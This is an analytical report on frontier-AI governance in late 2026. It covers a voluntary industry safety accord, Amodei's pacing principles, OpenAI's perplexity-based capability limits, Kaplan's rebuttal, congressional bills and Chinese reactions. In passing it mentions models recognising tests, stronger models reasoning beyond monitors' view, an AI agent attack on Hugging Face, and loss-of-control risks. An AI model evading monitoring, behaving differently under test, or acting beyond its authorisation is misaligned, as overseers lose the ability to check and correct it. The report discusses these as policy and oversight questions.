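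The most detailed criticism came from Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies as deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he argues that the accord fails this standard. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and he writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike both words from such an agreement because nobody can prove a breach. He considers the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments AI companies gave the Biden administration in 2023.

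Martin slightly understates how much the companies promised. He writes that the firm word "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings, but near the end the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits. A company that never hired an auditor would have broken its word, and might face a claim that it deceived its customers. However, the accord sets no deadline, and a company could satisfy it with a very light audit.

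### How an external auditor differs from an embedded evaluator

The accord lets a company choose either embedded evaluators or external auditors. An embedded evaluator can notice a problem while a model is still in training, whereas an external auditor may visit once a year, interview staff and read the records the company provides. In November, Amodei wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry" to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. That description is generous, because a company can comply by choosing the weaker arrangement.

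The auditor's role under the accord is also narrower than the one Amodei proposed. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which leaves the company to decide what they are intended to do. If a control is a system that records every message the company's agents exchange, an auditor could truthfully report that it works, even if nobody at the company could read 70,000 messages in time to stop an attack. Amodei wanted evaluators to help assess alignment itself, so they could object that such a control was inadequate.

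The accord sends the outside auditor's findings to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might never learn them, even if the auditor were as competent and honest as an embedded evaluator. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, can also inform the public, as METR's later contract with Anthropic allows.

The table compares both September agreements with the three steps of Amodei's plan.

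| Amodei's step | Taken up in part | Not taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Six companies committed to an outside auditor or evaluator | Ongoing, employee-like access, and a law requiring it |
| Common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies | The six companies will meet regularly to set safety standards | Any limit on pace, and an explicit antitrust waiver |
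| Coordination with China, together with tighter export controls | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Any of his four levels of agreement, and tighter export controls |

The antitrust waiver is the least certain entry. Connor Martin suggests that Trump's signature on a promise to hold regular meetings could signal that federal officials would not prosecute the companies for talking about safety. That would give Amodei some of what he wanted. But a signal from the president does not stop customers from suing, and four had already sued on 18 September. The companies promised to discuss standards and best practices, so the accord would also give them little help in defending an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

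### Whether Washington had accepted oversight

On a favourable reading, Washington had refused pacing but accepted oversight. On 14 September, Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Fifteen days later he put his name to an accord that included outside assessments, supervision by company boards, and the possibility of future laws. Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also described the accord as a positive step in many ways, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

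Defenders of the accord also argue that it was faster than legislation, because the House was in recess until after the November elections and six companies could hire auditors sooner than Congress could pass a law. The accord also brought in companies that had promised little before. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised embedded evaluators, but Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis had offered Amodei only general support. The accord committed their companies, along with Meta and Nvidia, to specific kinds of checks. Amodei, who had the most reason to want more, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

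The less favourable reading is that the unenforceable accord changed very little. Marcus summarised it as the companies agreeing not to be regulated and asking the public to trust them. Jeff Ladish, an AI safety advocate, wrote that "self-regulation isn't working", and the many incidents disclosed that month supported his view. Connor Martin argues that a company has a business reason to move staff and computing power from capability to safety only if an extra dollar spent on safety earns at least as much as one spent on capability. He cites Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. The accord does not remove any of the strong reasons a company losing that much has to hurry.

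Companies sometimes accept such costs without a law. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports, and OpenAI had just paused training and delayed a release. But these decisions followed alarming incidents and did not result from the accord. Anthropic's contract with METR in October wasn't a result of it either, because Amodei had already promised that access on 12 September.

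Critics are right about the accord's legal force, and its defenders are right that Trump had changed his position since mid-September. But "accepted oversight" overstates the change, because the government did not agree to oversee anything. Trump endorsed a system in which companies choose their own auditors, who report to the companies' boards. The accord gives officials no right to learn which auditor a company has hired or what the auditor found.

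## Where the proposals and the refusals stood by early December 2026

Washington and Beijing had agreed in September to hold their next exchange on AI in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen that month, but neither government published much about their discussion. On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders separately released more detailed plans for slowing development.

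### The November talks

Shortly before the trip, Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on the dialogue had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported that he said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. He expects to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen but warns against illusions about the two countries' differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

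*The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg Opinion column (Thorbecke, 2026), gives the fullest account of the result. China's official summary had one line on AI: the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination, prevent the security risks of AI" and keep it under human control. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. Bessent added that the leaders did not want AI to be "autonomous for major military actions", which Thorbecke called the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

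Even the phrase "joint guardrails" was a change for Trump, who had said in September that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because America was leading. The military point sounds broader than the 2024 Xi-Biden agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But nobody has defined a "major" action, and the Chinese line Thorbecke quotes does not mention military use.

There appears to be no public record of a separate session of the dialogue, its participants, or anything more specific they said about frontier risks. There is also no public sign that the incident channel was working by early December.

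In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that, for such a channel, each government would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. He says the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and probably assign technical staff to the channel.

Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected officials to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage.

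### Amodei's principles for a law

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In September he had said little about what a law should contain. He now outlined five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
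2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access.
4. Companies would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Several of these rules would apply before a model reaches customers, which is when the summer's incidents happened. The June plan dealt mainly with releases.

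The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but may soon be able to. He considered a waiting period a promising way to keep the process from "accelerating out of control", according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

A simple calculation shows how it might work. Suppose that a company needs G days to build its next model with the help of the newest one, and has to wait w days before it starts. Each generation then takes

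G + w days.

If G is 180 days, a 90-day wait makes each generation take 50% longer. If AI cut G to 10 days, the same wait would make each generation take ten times as long. The rule therefore slows development modestly at moderate speeds and very sharply if self-improvement runs away. However fast the research became, a company could complete only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

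The calculation overstates how much the rule would slow progress, because companies could continue their research with older models during the wait. The rule also limits the number of generations, but not how much better each one is. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objected that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration from the current pace. The example supports his objection, because if AI cut G from 180 days to 60, a generation would take 150 days even with the longest wait, which is still less than the original 180.

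The fifth principle, the pacing rule, depends on choosing good thresholds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They feared that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any rule based on tests, including the power to block models. It affects the waiting period less, because an inspector only needs to know when a model finished training and what the company has used it for.

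In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, made a similar complaint about the risk assessments. He supported requiring them but did not see how to write the requirement so that an unwilling company couldn't game it. He noted that Anthropic itself had written one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and kept another for its own use.

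Amodei also answered some of the accusations officials had made in September. Bessent had suspected the companies of wanting an exemption from liability, but Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. David Sacks had argued that liability would make the companies careful enough, and Amodei wrote that it was not sufficient by itself. He wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

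Amodei's position on China changed little. He welcomed the incident channel in a footnote but still wanted the United States to hold "the line on export controls". Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supported for this purpose. Beijing's main objection to the first essay therefore also applies to the second.

Amodei again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. China could not overtake anyone during such a pause, so the first reason would no longer apply. The case against it would then depend mostly on whether companies can build AI safely.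 Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believed they could, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's voluntary measures, a strategy he called the "Race to the Top". When new employees said that a particular safety practice had attracted them, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he said those companies then took more interest in the practice. He acknowledged that Anthropic had the most influence when it was ahead, but that being ahead also sped up the field.

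Anthropic's largest new measure was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Global News reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

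Anthropic also adopted its own rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the period might grow. By the calculation above, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, so for now the rule tests whether a company can follow such a limit more than it slows development.

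Tech Trenches, a critical blog, argued that outsiders could not check the six-week delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and would decide when the work was done. It also reported that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

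The prospectus makes the delay less newsworthy but easier to believe because, as the blog conceded, a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. The point about products is fair, although Anthropic did hold some back. According to Global News, the company had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

Embedded evaluators, who could settle questions like these, had begun work. METR signed its agreement with Anthropic in October, and in November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. When Amodei claimed in September that AI was accelerating AI research, he relied on what the companies said about themselves. METR's figure is better evidence. The acceleration is large, though not one in which AI works without people.

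Mowshowitz doubted that the evaluators had everything they had been promised. He praised Anthropic and then OpenAI for making the commitment, but wrote that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies were protecting their intellectual property. Some protection is reasonable, since a leaked training method would help competitors, but evaluators can't judge whether training methods are safe without seeing them.

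### OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

OpenAI published its proposal in two parts. On 22 November, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested a way to measure progress in a paper titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used his measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

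They proposed that the labs agree on a series of limits. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also argued that careful labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

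The measure they chose, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a text that it did not see in training and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p,

and perplexity is e^L. Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

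These improvements look small, but Pachocki associates them with enormous changes in ability, from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics and hacking. He also wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. This unpredictability is a reason to watch the loss closely, but it also makes a limit hard to set, because nobody knows what a model just beyond it could do.

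Perplexity does have advantages, since the loss can keep falling after models have mastered the ordinary benchmarks, and it reflects progress whether people or AI systems did the research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who considers perplexity much better than measuring computing power alone, because much of AI's contribution to research seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

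Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki conceded. Labs test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also does not capture improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, near which small gains might represent large leaps in intelligence.

Altman and Brockman also did not specify in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

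### Why Kaplan thought the measure was easy to game

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own pretraining losses in return, but he saw three problems with using the loss as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. Kaplan compared the loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. The table shows four OpenAI models, with figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

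| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern. Their losses were almost identical, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

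The second problem is that labs could game the measurement. They normally want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit they would benefit from a higher one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argued that a lab could adjust its training to raise the measured loss at almost no cost, without making the model any weaker. It might, for example, train less on the kind of text used in the test. A lab could also make a finished model do badly on benchmarks, but that would be harder to hide once customers had used it.

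Kaplan's third objection was that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. In its tests, models with more pretraining also had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that this comparison is less reliable than it looks because newer models are better at recognising tests.

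He conceded that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, without writing it where people can read it. This supports OpenAI's case, because pretraining is a sensible thing to measure if the first limit is meant to keep models open to monitoring. Kaplan thought developers could still catch specific kinds of misconduct by making their monitoring models more powerful too.

Besides the loss, he wanted to track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supported embedded evaluators and a waiting period. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists disagreed less about the principle than about how much to rely on a single number.

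Kaplan also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law that Amodei proposed in June would have applied above a threshold of computing power. If Congress had set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the law would not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

### Washington after the November elections

Neither Lotz nor Common Dreams reported an administration response to the two proposals. The administration's known position was still Trump's refusal in September and his remark in Shenzhen about joint guardrails. The prospects for a law in Congress had improved. Lotz expected the balance of power to shift after the November elections and saw growing calls for restrictions, but Trump could still veto a bill.

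By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all would leave stricter state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

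Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, which would remove the objection that Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, that would be mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei feared a swarm of agents might seize the internet.

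Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. Their September bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar replied to Amodei's second essay by calling again for a ban. The bill would do what Amodei explicitly rejected, and it would not bind Chinese developers.

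Critics also compared the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of Amodei's new proposals but wrote that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay recommended.

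The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would change. That explanation does not cover the narrow power to block models, which is much weaker than what Amodei had asked for in June and again in November. Amodei promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would oppose strong bills in practice, and suggested writing the law that Amodei described and asking the company to support it publicly.

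### Beijing's advisers and China's companies

The clearest Chinese response came from government advisers and academics at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. The *South China Morning Post* reported their remarks the next day, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal's summary includes no new statement from the Chinese government.

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that hinder AI "because of one concern or another", and wanted them only for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. That exception is large and could easily include AI that builds its own successors, which would make Gao's position closer to Amodei's than it first appears.

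Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it. If he is right, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems, because they will learn too late which ones are dangerous. Amodei's case for slowing the whole frontier rests on the same uncertainty.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted empirical evidence and market forces, rather than a few chief executives, to set the pace of development. He also wanted strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Amodei had used the same comparison in June for rules that would control releases but not the pace of training.

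Thorbecke looked at companies instead of officials, and argued that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. She cited an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent had published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek had commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Alibaba had added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

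She saw pressure at home as well as from abroad. Chinese officials had announced plans to legislate on the whole life cycle of AI. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of control were already present and measurable. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie said that making recursive self-improvement safe would require international cooperation.

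Outside evaluations are an advance on private testing because it is harder for a company to ignore a result that others know about. Some of the other evidence is weaker. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had been available since at least the spring, so the assessment seems to have come too late to influence its release. Alibaba may have kept its best model closed to make money from it.

Thorbecke thought the new research weakened the American argument that the United States cannot slow down because of China. The research does weaken the claim that Chinese developers ignore the dangers. But a company can publish a long safety report and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow, and none of the Chinese companies she named had promised to slow down.
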